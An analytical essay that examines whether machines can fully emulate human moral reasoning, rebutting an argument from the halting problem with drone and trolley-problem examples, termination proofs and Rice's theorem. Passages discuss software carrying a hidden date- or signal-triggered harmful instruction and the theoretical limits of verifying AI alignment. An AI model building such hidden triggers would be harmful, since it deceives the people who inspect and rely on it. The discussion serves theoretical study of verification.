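# Can a machine fully emulate human moral reasoning? Whether the limit lies in the agent or in its process

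## Explicit ethical machines, and what it would mean to emulate moral reasoning

Machine ethics is the study of how computer systems could make moral decisions and how people could tell whether they make them well. Some of its problems are about engineering, such as getting a household robot to weigh its owner's safety against its owner's wishes, and others are philosophical, such as whether a machine could reason about right and wrong as a person does or only produce answers that look the same. People who doubt that it could reason this way usually argue that machines lack consciousness or free will. In a 2024 essay, Massimo Passamonti instead focused on the machine's process, arguing that its computation cannot fully match human moral decision-making. Judging between these positions requires some vocabulary from ethics and one theorem from the theory of computation.

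### Moor's four categories

In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four categories that writers on the subject still use. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) illustrates them with everyday examples.

- **Ethical-impact agents** have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
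- **Implicit ethical agents** have moral considerations built into their design. A cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right amount, though nothing in its program represents honesty.
- **Explicit ethical agents** can identify the moral information in a range of situations and work out from it what to do, even when principles conflict. For want of real ones, Moor pointed to the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act.
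- **Full ethical agents** make moral judgements, can often justify them, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something). Moor's example is a normal adult human.

An explicit ethical machine represents moral considerations and reasons from them to a choice. Moor described such a machine as acting from ethics, whereas an implicit ethical machine only acts according to it.

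That definition depends on what goes on inside the machine. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, think this makes it useless for regulators, because modern systems are too opaque to inspect. They would classify machines from the outside. If the maker of a robotic floor cleaner can guarantee that it will never push a toddler down the stairs, the robot is an implicit agent, and a push would be a malfunction, like an electric shock from a toaster. The robot is explicit if an observer's best theory of its behaviour identifies some actions as the ethical ones and predicts that it will tend to choose them, but nobody can guarantee that it always will. Oddly, this means that a perfectly reliable machine cannot be explicit. The outside view also doesn't suit the question here, because whether a machine's computation falls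 short of human reasoning depends on what goes on inside it. This report therefore keeps Moor's definition.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, use the field's usual definitions of the two main ways to build such a machine. A top-down system applies an ethical theory from philosophy to the decision it faces. A bottom-up system learns ethical behaviour from data. Hybrids combine the two, for instance by learning how good or bad various outcomes are and then applying a programmed theory to those values. Top-down systems are generally easier to check, since computer scientists have long experience of proving things about programs made of explicit rules. With a purely bottom-up system, they may have to rely on testing. Passamonti aimed his argument at bottom-up systems.

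### The agent claim and the process claim

The agent claim is that machines fall short because of what they are, for example because they lack consciousness or free will. The process claim is that they fall short because of how they compute their decisions.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, defends a strict form of the agent claim, on which anything less than a full ethical agent is not an agent at all. Moor leaned toward the process claim. He observed that a chess program has no consciousness but plays good chess because it gets adequate information and processes it well, and he saw no obvious reason why ethics should differ. The two claims are not entirely separate. Dennis and Fisher define a full moral agent as one that can decide its own criteria of right and wrong, and they don't mention consciousness. On that definition, agency depends partly on what a system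 can work out.

It matters which claim is true because a better program might repair a defect of process, whereas a defect of the agent might remain however the agent was reprogrammed. Dennis and Fisher describe a small, repairable defect in smart-home software that follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad results. One of its conditions is that a bad result may never be the means to a good one. In the test case, a fire breaks out at night and the occupants need the lights on to see their way out. The designers had given the lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity, and the occupants' safety a value of +10. The software therefore treated the lights as a bad result that was a means to a good one, and ruled out the evacuation. The favourable total of +9 made no difference, because the principle requires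 an action to pass every condition.

The designers had not foreseen this, and at first could not agree on a remedy. They now lean towards treating the electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that its cost is no longer on the causal path to the front door. This change would make the house evacuate without making it any more conscious.

This kind of repair can fix a defect of process only if some possible program would be free of the defect. Moor granted, for the sake of argument, that no algorithm tells anyone exactly what to do in every situation. But people manage to act ethically without one, so he asked why a robot couldn't be given an equivalent of whatever procedure they use. Anyone who thinks the defect is permanent has to answer him by identifying either something in the human procedure that no program could carry out or a problem that affects every program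 but not people.

### Three standards of emulation

Whether a machine can emulate moral reasoning also depends on how much has to match. A machine emulates verdicts if it reaches the same answers as people, procedure if it reaches them by the same steps, and agency if it is a moral agent in doing so.

Suppose a woman has promised to meet her elderly father off the noon train. On the way to the station she sees a boy struggling in a canal. She stops, gets him out, and misses the train. Now suppose engineers have trained a program on a hundred thousand short descriptions of conflicts like this one, each labelled with the verdict most people gave. They type in the woman's situation, and the program outputs that she should stop and help, so it has emulated her verdict in this case.

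The program may have reached the same answer in a very different way. The woman noticed that nobody else was near the water and judged that her father would be worried but unharmed. She still thought her promise counted for something, which is why she rang him afterwards to apologise. The program may only have added up weights attached to words, with a high weight for "boy" and "canal" and a low one for "noon". A tester could expose this by changing the case so that the boy is having a swimming lesson with an instructor beside him. The woman would walk on, but the program might still recommend a rescue.

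The right test case can reveal a difference in procedure by producing different verdicts, but some procedures differ without ever disagreeing. One person may work out 25 × 16 by long multiplication and another by turning it into 100 × 4, and the two methods will agree on every multiplication problem. Agreement on a finite list of dilemmas is even weaker evidence that two reasoners use the same procedure, because many different procedures fit any such list.

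Next, suppose the engineers rebuild the program so that it follows the woman's steps in order. It checks for bystanders, estimates the father's distress, and records the broken promise as a reason to apologise. The program now emulates her procedure, but whether it is a moral agent remains open. Someone who holds the agent claim will say that the boy's life does not matter to the program, and that nobody could sensibly blame it for leaving him in the water.

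These standards are not cumulative. A visitor from another planet might be a moral agent in every sense and still reason by steps no human uses. A machine's failure to copy the human procedure therefore does not by itself show that it is not a moral agent.

Much of machine ethics has aimed at the standard of verdicts, or something near it. *Artificial morality* (2005), an early paper on top-down and bottom-up methods, describes the design of artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents as a principal goal of its field. Moor wanted a little more. He suggested measuring a robot's competence by comparing its decisions with human ones and by asking it to justify them, and he preferred the second method because people so often disagree about the decisions. But a justification is also an output. A machine could produce a persuasive one that had no part in how it reached its decision,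 so even this test does not assess procedure.

### The halting problem

The theorem behind Passamonti's version of the process claim concerns Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A finite table lists what the machine does for each combination of symbol and current state: which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. Some entries may tell it to stop. Given unlimited time, a Turing machine can calculate anything an ordinary computer can, so a proof that no Turing machine can do some task applies to every program anyone could write. Whether it also applies to human brains depends on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system can.

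The halting problem is the task of telling, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. No program can do this for all cases. The usual proof, which Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out in a paragraph, goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone has written a checker. Given any program and any input, it always reports correctly, after a finite time, whether that program halts on that input.
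2. Use the checker as a part in a new program, Q. The input to Q is itself a program, P. Q runs the checker to find out whether P would halt if it received its own text as input.
3. If the report is "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If the report is "runs forever", Q stops at once.
4. Now run Q on its own text. If the checker reports that Q halts, Q loops. If it reports that Q runs forever, Q stops. Either way the report is wrong, so no such checker exists.

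Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur there, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis coined the name "halting problem" in 1958. But Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol. That problem translates easily into the halting problem, so Hamkins and Nenu think he deserves qualified credit.

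The halting theorem shows that every checker gives a wrong answer, or no answer, for at least one program. That program can differ from checker to checker, and no single program makes every checker fail. Any program with a given input either halts or runs forever, so if one checker always prints "halts" and another always prints "runs forever", one of them is right about it. Perhaps nobody knows which one, but the theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program and input.

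Case-by-case work can settle a great many halting questions. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) covers the Turing machines with five states and two symbols, each starting on a blank tape. After removing redundant variants, the team had 181,385,789 machines, and they proved for each one whether it halts. A computer has checked the proof. The slowest machine to halt takes 47,176,870 steps. Because no universal checker can exist, the team wrote many partial ones, each of which works for a large family of machines, and then proved the last 13 cases individually. One of those 13 enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, so nobody could have discovered the loop by watching the machine run.

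For some other machines, deciding whether they halt is as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. A 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved that hypothesis with Claude, an AI model made by his employer Anthropic, and a computer check confirmed the proof within a day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It follows that the 744-state machine never halts, but settling this one case does not affect the halting theorem.

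The standard axioms of set theory may not be enough to prove whether a particular program halts. For example, a 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in those axioms and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency, so a proof that the machine never halts has to assume something more. This problem arises only with programs that run forever, since anyone can show that a program halts by running it until it does. Engineers who want assurance that their moral program will halt need a proof only for that program, and they can design the program to make the proof easy.

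### Undecidable and intractable

A question is undecidable when it has infinitely many instances and no single program answers all of them correctly. A question with finitely many instances is always decidable, because a table of the right answers is a program, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. The woman's dilemma at the canal is a single instance, so it cannot be undecidable, however painful it may be. Only a general question could be undecidable, such as one about all possible dilemmas or all the programs that might handle them.

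An intractable problem is one that a program can solve in principle, but the time or memory needed grows too fast to be practical. For example, a program might choose which stranded people to fetch in a few small boats by comparing every possible group of passengers. Each extra person doubles the number of groups, so *n* people give 2<sup>*n*</sup>. At a billion groups a second, 60 people take about 36 years and 100 people take about 40 trillion years. There are often faster methods than trying every possibility, so computer scientists call a problem intractable only when no method avoids this sort of growth, or when nobody has found one that does.

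The halting problem changes from undecidable to intractable when memory is limited. A real computer with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> configurations. If it receives no outside input and is still running after 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, it must have repeated a configuration, and it will loop forever. So a program can decide whether such a computer halts by simulating it and counting the steps. With 300 bits of memory, about enough to store forty letters of text, the count could reach 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

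Faster hardware doesn't help with an undecidable question. If a question is intractable, however, a designer can often accept a good answer instead of the best one. For example, a program that only has to find a reasonable group of passengers for the boats may need less than a second.

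## The drone thought experiment and the argument from the halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that explicit ethical machines with bottom-up morals can't reason about right and wrong as people do, and so can't be moral agents. His main example is a military drone that may never finish deciding what to do. No one seems to have published a reply to the essay, so the objections below address its steps directly, though several borrow from authors who applied the same theorem to other questions.

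### The argument step by step

Passamonti first puts moral problems in a form that a computer could take as input. An algorithmic moral question is whether an act *x* has a moral property *P*, such as being permissible. The act must also be consistent with the agent's prior commitments, *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C*<sub>*n*</sub>. For the woman at the canal, *x* would be stopping to help, *P* would be moral rightness, and one commitment would be her promise to her father. Her case suggests that the consistency condition is too strict if taken literally, because stopping breaks the promise. A usable version has to let some commitments outweigh others.

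The drone in the thought experiment has three commitments, which come into conflict when it meets human shields, people whose presence is meant to deter an attack. Passamonti asks how anyone could know that the drone will reach a decision rather than compute forever. He imagines a second device, the Moral Checking Machine, that would certify in advance that the drone will decide, but argues that the halting theorem makes such a device impossible.

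With the unstated steps filled in, the argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral reasoning can take the form of an algorithm that answers algorithmic moral questions.
2. An explicit ethical machine with bottom-up morals reasons by running such an algorithm, so the theory of Turing machines applies to it.
3. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in all scenarios.
4. Nobody can guarantee that a machine will do so without a Moral Checking Machine, which would report, for any machine and any moral question, whether the machine will reach an answer.
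5. The halting theorem rules out a Moral Checking Machine.
6. A human operator in the drone's position would always reach a decision.
7. Therefore the machine cannot fully emulate human moral reasoning and is not a moral agent. The fault lies in its process and not in the kind of thing it is.

The fifth premise is correct. Any program can be turned into a moral reasoner, though a very bad one, by adding a final instruction that prints "permissible" when the program stops. This reasoner answers its moral question if and only if the original program halts. A Moral Checking Machine that worked for every moral reasoner could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which no machine can do, by the halting theorem.

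Passamonti writes that the halting problem makes moral reasoning computationally intractable for these machines, but the halting theorem is about undecidability. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats undecidability and intractability as separate obstacles to checking an AI system, and uses "unverifiability" to cover both. An argument that the drone would take too long to decide would need evidence about running times. Since the essay relies on the halting theorem instead, the fairest reading is that its argument is about whether the drone will decide at all.

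### One drone and every possible machine

The halting theorem limits what checkers can do, so it rules out the Moral Checking Machine but implies nothing about the drone in particular. Passamonti summarises the theorem as the impossibility of predicting with certainty whether a computational process will halt, which makes every process sound unpredictable. The argument works only if every checker fails on the drone. But no machine defeats every checker, as the proof of the theorem made clear, because even a checker that gives the same answer for every program may happen to be right about that machine.

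A defender of the essay could reply that a lucky guess is not a proof, and this seems right. Anyone who launches an armed drone wants a reason to believe that it will decide. So the useful question is whether engineers could prove that this drone will reach a decision, and the essay's standard of "all scenarios" makes that harder. They can confirm that a program halts in one situation by running it until it stops. If the number of possible situations is unlimited, they cannot test them all and need a proof that covers every one.

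Proofs like this exist for large programs. In 1949 Alan Turing described what became the standard method. The programmer looks for a whole number that never falls below zero and gets smaller with each pass through a loop. Such a number can't keep falling forever, so the program must stop. Computers can now do much of the searching. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, describe an automatic prover that can handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, with nested loops and other features that make code hard to analyse. They tried it on device drivers, the software through which an operating system controls hardware such as a printer. They want such code to be able to "always react", which is close to what Passamonti wants from a moral agent.

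*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) defines the task of checking whether a program always halts so that a checker can return yes, no or "don't know". The checker counts as accurate if it never returns a wrong yes or a wrong no. The halting theorem implies that an accurate checker must return "don't know" for some programs. If the drone's program were one of them, the engineers could try another method of proof or rewrite the program until the checker returned yes. The argument requires both remedies to fail, and the essay gives no reason to expect this.

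Someone could build a drone that nobody can certify at present. For example, the drone could be made to wait, before choosing, until a 25-state Turing machine halts, which happens only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Nobody knows whether that drone would ever choose. But the uncertainty comes entirely from the number theory, and removing the Turing machine would remove it.

### The drone's decision in seventeen steps

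The drone's choice is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose it can either strike or hold fire, and has three commitments with different weights. (These commitments and weights are illustrative and do not come from the essay.) An option scores 1 on each commitment it keeps and 0 on each it breaks. Once the human shields appear, the scores are as follows.

| Commitment | Weight | Strike | Hold fire |
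|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid killing civilians | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Destroy the target | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Protect friendly troops nearby | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **4** | **5** |

The drone strikes if striking has the higher total and otherwise holds fire, so it still reaches a decision in a tie. It looks up six scores, multiplies each by a weight, does two additions for each option and compares the totals, which takes 6 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 17 steps. Holding fire totals 5 and striking totals 4, so the drone holds fire. Before the shields appeared, striking would also have kept the commitment to civilians. Striking would then have totaled 9 against 5 for holding fire, and the drone would have struck, again after 17 steps.

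With *m* options and *n* commitments, the same method takes 3*mn* − 1 steps. Ten options and a hundred commitments would need 2,999 steps, a trivial number for a computer. The number of steps remaining also gives Turing's method the decreasing whole number it requires. For the drone, this number starts at 17 and drops by one with each step, whatever the scores are. The proof therefore covers every combination of scores that the drone's sensors could produce, including those from situations its designers never imagined.

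The halting problem argument is about whether the drone reaches a decision, and this drone always does. Adding up weights may still be a poor way to decide whether to kill people, and a different set of weights would have the drone fire through the shields.

A real drone would also have to recognise civilians in a video feed, and it would have learned both this and its commitments from data, but learning doesn't make halting any harder to prove. An ordinary trained neural network with a fixed number of layers does the same number of multiplications and additions for every image. There may be billions of them, but the designers know the number in advance. Training changes the values that the network multiplies, not the number of steps. This is a problem for the essay, because it means that many bottom-up systems are among the easiest programs to certify for halting, even though they are hard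 to check for almost anything else. The exceptions are learned systems that can reason for an unlimited number of steps before they answer. For these, a guarantee depends on some rule that makes them stop, such as a time limit.

Perhaps the drone must find an act that is strictly consistent with all three commitments, rather than weigh them against each other. Neither option would then be permitted, because striking breaks the commitment to civilians and holding fire breaks the other two. But the drone discovers this after at most six checks, and its program can then stop and report that no permitted act exists. The drone faces a moral dilemma rather than a computation that never ends.

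The drone would compute endlessly only if its designers added an instruction such as "if no option passes, start again". It would then repeat the six checks until it ran out of fuel, as long as the shields stayed where they were. Anyone who read the program could predict this, and a simple checker could distinguish this drone from the weighted one, which always decides.

### Deciding without a certificate

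Even if the drone's program were too complicated for anyone to certify, it might still reach a decision in every scenario. Whether a program halts depends on its instructions and its input, not on whether anyone can prove that it halts. Blanchard and colleagues had to settle 13 Turing machines one by one, and the proofs did not change how those machines behaved.

The essay conflates two senses of "might". If nobody can certify the drone, then for all anyone knows it might fail to decide. That is a claim about what people know, but Passamonti needs to show a limit on what the drone can do. Similarly, someone who hasn't done the calculation could say that 2<sup>61</sup> − 1 might not be prime, even though it is.

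Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, starts from the same theorem but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He represents each decider as a Turing machine that takes in a description of a yes-or-no decision and outputs yes or no, or never answers. He then defines a function that gives each decider's answer to each decision, or F (for "fail") if the decider never answers. A small extension of the halting proof shows that no program can compute this function. So deciders cannot in general know beforehand what they will decide, or even whether they will decide.

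Lloyd thinks people feel that their choices are free because they can't find out what they will choose without going through the process of choosing. The test in his title is meant to identify decision makers that tend to believe they have free will, and he allows that some could be machines. He does not claim that unpredictability makes anyone free. But if he is right, the lack of an advance certificate is a normal part of making decisions, and Passamonti can't treat it as a sign that the drone is not a moral agent.

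It is also unclear why moral agency should require a decision in every case. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), which proposes a framework for challenging the moral decisions of machines, says that a traditional moral agent has a sense of self and is accountable for its actions, and that existing ethical machines fall short of this. It doesn't require a guaranteed decision in every scenario.

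Accountability counts against such a requirement. Imagine a human operator who watches her screen, unable to make up her mind, until the target has driven away. Her commander may well blame her for not deciding, and the blame makes sense only if she was still a moral agent while she hesitated. If she remains a moral agent despite an actual failure to decide, it is hard to see how the mere possibility of one could disqualify the drone. There may be other good reasons to deny that the drone is a moral agent, but they would have to rest on something other than the halting theorem.

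### The conflict between the assumption and the conclusion

The most serious problem, I think most readers would agree, is one that no improvement to the drone example would fix.

The essay assumes that moral reasoning can take the form of an algorithm. It needs this assumption because the halting theorem is about programs. It then concludes that a machine cannot fully emulate human moral reasoning. But a Turing machine can run any algorithm. If human moral reasoning is an algorithm, then some program follows the same steps and so emulates it. That program would exist even if it were enormous and engineers never found it by training a machine on examples.

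On the same assumption, people are in the same position as the drone, because a universal checker is impossible for deciders in general, including people, as well as for machines. Lloyd accepts this. His result applies to any decider whose process follows systematic rules, such as the laws of physics, and one of his examples is a dog deciding whether to fight or flee. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) calls his treatment of agents as Turing machines an idealisation, which is fair, since nobody has written down a person's decision-making as a program. But the essay's first premise is an idealisation of the same kind, so if the theorem shows that the drone is not a moral agent, it also shows that the operator is not one.

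Now suppose that human moral reasoning is not an algorithm. Then the conclusion follows without the drone, the Moral Checking Machine or the halting theorem, because no program can carry out uncomputable steps. But this assumes that people do something uncomputable when they reason about right and wrong, and the essay gives no independent argument for that claim. The halting theorem therefore fails to support the conclusion whether or not moral reasoning is an algorithm.

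Passamonti could avoid the contradiction by holding that moral questions have an algorithmic form but people answer them partly by some other means. The essay draws on the dual-process model from moral psychology, in which quick intuition works alongside slow deliberation, and perhaps intuition interrupts deliberation that would otherwise go on forever. However, a programmer can also write a quick routine that interrupts a slow one, so Passamonti would still need evidence that human intuition does something no program could do.

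### Would a human operator always decide?

The contrast with people also depends on the premise that a human operator in the drone's position would always reach a decision. Passamonti asserts this without arguing for it.

Turing (1950) responded to a similar argument, which he called the mathematical objection. For any digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer, and some people took this to reveal a weakness that human minds don't share. Turing replied that it had "only been stated, without any sort of proof" that human minds are free of such limits.

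He did not think this settled the matter. He granted that people feel genuinely superior when a machine gives a definite answer to a question on which it is bound to fail, because they know the answer is wrong. But people make too many mistakes of their own to be very pleased about it. They have also beaten only one machine, and another may be able to answer the question that defeated the first. Similarly, if one drone got stuck over the human shields and an operator did not, she would have done better than that drone, but a drone with a different program might do as well as she did.

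The comparison between drone and operator also applies two standards of evidence. The essay accepts the ordinary expectation that the operator will make up her mind, but requires a guarantee that the drone will decide in every scenario. By the operator's standard, a drone that has decided promptly in thousands of tests passes too. The operator fails the drone's standard, because nobody has a description of her reasoning from which to prove anything. There is such a proof for the seventeen-step drone's program, assuming the hardware keeps working, but no comparable proof for the operator, even assuming she stays awake and well.

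### Responding to new facts

On a more charitable reading of the essay, halting matters only because it allows an agent to respond when the facts change, as a moral agent must. An operator who had decided to strike and could no longer take in that civilians had arrived would have stopped reasoning morally at that point. The same would be true of a machine stuck in an endless calculation. On this reading, the third premise becomes the claim that a moral agent must be guaranteed to respond to new facts.

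This version is more plausible as a claim about morality, and a theorem still supports it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no checkable set of rules can confirm every program that always answers eventually as having that property, although checkers can do so for restricted families of programs or under a time limit.

The nearest idea in philosophy comes from the debate over free will. Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier events caused it, so long as they caused it in the right way. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which argues that language models are not morally responsible agents, considers a compatibilist view that it traces to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which the action should come from a mechanism that is responsive to reasons. But Fischer and Ravizza do not require the mechanism to respond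 every time. They want their theory to hold weak-willed people responsible when they recognise a good reason to act and then fail to act on it. The charitable reading would therefore need a further argument that moral agency requires a guaranteed response, since a general capacity to respond seems to be enough for responsibility.

It would also have to separate responding from halting, because a program can do either without the other. Suppose the designers delete the commitment to civilians from the seventeen-step drone. It now reaches a decision even faster, but it fires through the shields because their arrival makes no difference to its totals. By contrast, the software that flies a drone normally keeps reading the sensors and adjusting the controls until someone turns it off. If the original drone repeated its seventeen steps once a second, its program as a whole would never halt, yet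 it would switch from striking to holding fire within about a second of detecting the shields. The designers need each round of the calculation to finish and to use the morally relevant facts. A proof of termination can establish that each round finishes. Whether it uses those facts depends on what the drone can perceive and what it counts as important, and the halting theorem does not bear on either.

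Finally, the charitable reading would need a reason why engineers couldn't limit ethical machines to the kinds of program they know how to certify. The best reason is probably that moral reasoning is open-ended. People can consider any argument put to them, including an unfamiliar one that takes years to think through, and a program simple enough to certify might be unable to do this. If so, that would count against the seventeen-step drone as a model of human reasoning. But a person who is free to follow any argument has no guarantee of finishing it either. Passamonti would have to show that people can combine open-ended reasoning with a guaranteed response, and that no program could do the same.

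## Proofs that no program can always find or recognise the right act

The halting theorem limits programs that inspect other programs, and Passamonti's drone doesn't inspect any. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) describe a robot that does. Its moral task is to judge someone else's software, so the theorem applies to it, and they prove that no program given this task always makes the right choice.

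Their main result concerns whether a machine can find the right act. Verifying that it will is a separate question, because a machine might act rightly in every situation even if nobody could prove it. Most work on verification starts from Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting theorem.

### Four cases on the tracks

Englert and colleagues use variants of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to interfere with a runaway trolley. In the first, the trolley is heading for a group of children and the only other track has workmen on it, so neither choice is simply right, though one may be less bad.

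In the next two cases there is a right choice, but nobody can recognise it. A notorious villainess stands at a switch, apparently about to send the trolley towards the workmen, and the only way to stop her is to shoot her. In one version she is changing her mind and would let the trolley pass. In the other she pulls the lever, but the switch has rusted in place. Either way, shooting her would injure her needlessly. A human would do no better than a robot, because the villainess's decision is not yet settled in the first version and neither would know in the second that the switch has rusted.

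In the fourth case, neither excuse applies. The villainess, who says she has reformed, is now the engineer who wrote the software for a new automatic switch. The software might contain a hidden instruction that sends a trolley towards workers on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. (The Michelangelo computer virus also activated on a particular date.) She delivers the device in person and hands over the full source code. A robot guard must hold her while it checks the software. If the software is safe on every possible input, the guard must eventually release her; otherwise, it must keep her in custody. The check has no time limit.

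No program makes the right choice for every piece of software the engineer might deliver, even though exactly one choice is right, all the information is available, and the software is deterministic.

In a stronger version, she also promises that her software runs in linear time, meaning that for some fixed number *c*, it always stops within *cn* + *c* steps after receiving *n* signals. If *c* is 10, it handles 100 signals in at most 1,010 steps. The promise seems to help the robot a great deal, because it rules out endless loops and so lets the robot try any sequence of signals and be certain of seeing the result.

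### From the halting problem to the switch

The promise doesn't help enough. Proposition 10 of the paper is that no program can decide, for all software with such a promise, whether some input would make it carry out a given instruction. The proof is a reduction: it shows that a program with this ability could also solve the halting problem. With the engineer's switch as the example, it goes like this:

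1. Take any program B and any input *y*. The aim is to find out whether B halts on *y*.
2. Write switch software, A, with B and *y* stored inside it. When A receives a sequence of *n* signals, it simulates the first *n* steps of B running on *y*.
3. If B halts within those *n* steps, A sends the trolley towards the workers. If B is still running, A sets the switch safely. A then stops in either case.
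4. Suppose B halts after *N* steps. Then any sequence of *N* or more signals triggers the harmful instruction, so A is malicious.
5. Suppose B never halts. Then no sequence is long enough to trigger the instruction, so A is safe.
6. A robot that judged every A correctly would therefore reveal, for every B and *y*, whether B halts. No program can do that.

A satisfies the engineer's promise, because simulating *n* steps takes time roughly proportional to *n*. The promise guarantees a result for each sequence of signals, but there are infinitely many sequences, and the robot needs the results for all of them.

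Suppose B is the five-state Turing machine that runs for the most steps before halting. A tester who never sent more than 47 million signals at a time would see the switch work perfectly. If B were the 25-state Goldbach machine, the robot would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture before it knew whether to let the engineer go.

The robot cannot solve the problem by keeping the engineer in custody while it tests longer and longer sequences. This deals correctly with every guilty engineer, and the robot never has to announce that the software is malicious. But testing alone never proves that an engineer is innocent, so an innocent engineer is never released either.

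Every robot, however clever, either releases some guilty engineer or detains some innocent one forever. Suppose a robot eventually released every innocent engineer and no guilty one. Someone could then run it alongside a program that tries every sequence of signals in turn. If the software were safe, the robot would eventually release the engineer, and if it were malicious, the program would eventually find a harmful sequence. Together they would decide whether any given software is safe, which Proposition 10 shows to be undecidable.

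### Rare cases, hostile engineers and human guards

Each robot fails on infinitely many pieces of software. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the right answers for those. But infinitely many failures can still be rare, as square numbers are among whole numbers. Englert and colleagues leave open how common the failures are, and point out that it is hard to define "most" for an infinite collection. Even numbers make up half of the whole numbers in the usual order, but only a third if someone lists two odd numbers for every even one. Similarly, the share of programs that are hard to judge can depend on how people encode programs as text.

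No single engineer defeats every robot, just as no single program defeats every halting checker. The paper's abstract blurs this by describing one situation in which a robot provably cannot decide between two choices, but the proof shows that no robot handles the whole family of situations.

I would expect rarity to be little comfort against a hostile engineer who has read the robot's own program.

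She could write software that simulates the robot inspecting that software and misdirects a trolley if the simulated robot releases her. The software is then malicious if the robot releases her, but if the robot never does, the software is harmless and she is innocent.

Most moral choices are nothing like this. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, call the problem "somewhat special", which seems fair. The woman at the canal did not have to prove anything about infinitely many inputs before she went in after the boy. Englert and colleagues offer a military version, in which drones inspect the autopilots of vehicle convoys and must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. But here too, answering the moral question requires answering a question about programs.

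The case also relies on a demanding idea of the right act, in which the facts about the software settle what the guard should do, whether or not anyone could work them out. A guard who had searched for a year and found nothing might reasonably release the engineer and refuse to install her device, but the case doesn't allow this option. In their practical advice, Englert and colleagues suggest another option, which is to require the producers of intelligent machines to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. Checking such a proof is a finite, mechanical task. A robot that released engineers only after receiving a valid proof would never free a guilty one, assuming the specification was right. Some safe programs would have no proof in whatever system of axioms the robot accepted, but an honest engineer could usually write a simpler program that had one.

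The result also doesn't show whether people would do better. Englert and colleagues mention a version in which a person checks the code by hand, but they deliberately make no claim about it. Anyone who contrasts people with machines here still has to show that the person's check succeeds where every algorithm fails, a gap that Passamonti also left.

### Rice's theorem and the moral machine

Englert and colleagues note that Proposition 10 also applies to verification, because the software being inspected could be the robot's own. In that case, no program can tell, for every robot, whether it will ever carry out a forbidden instruction.

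Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is more general. For any non-trivial property of input-output behaviour, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is about input-output behaviour if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs "strike". The theorem does not cover whether a program has fewer than a thousand instructions, which another program can check by counting them.

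The theorem applies to ethics only if we treat being moral as a fact about input-output behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* treats alignment this way, defining it as a set of input-output functions. For much of its argument, the paper adopts the convention that a single bad response puts a program outside the set.

Suppose, then, that someone has a tester that can tell, for any program, whether it is moral in this sense. A program that never responds to anything presumably isn't moral, since it never helps anyone. Let G be a program that is moral. For any program B and input *y*, build a machine M that first runs B on *y*, whatever situation it faces, and then does what G would do. If B halts, M gives the same answers as G, so M is moral. If B never halts, M never responds, so it isn't. The tester's verdict on M would reveal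 whether B halts, so there can be no such tester. (If silence counts as moral, the same argument works with an immoral program in place of G.)

The theorem itself is beyond doubt. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof whose hard cases come from polynomial equations, not from programs that refer to themselves. So the difficulty does not depend on paradoxical programs like the one in the usual proof of the halting theorem.

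The consequences for real machines are more limited. According to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which proposes teaching students to test marketing claims against the theorem, verification tools can never give total guarantees. This is true of a tool that has to work on arbitrary programs, but engineers can choose to build only programs they can verify, such as the seventeen-step drone's.

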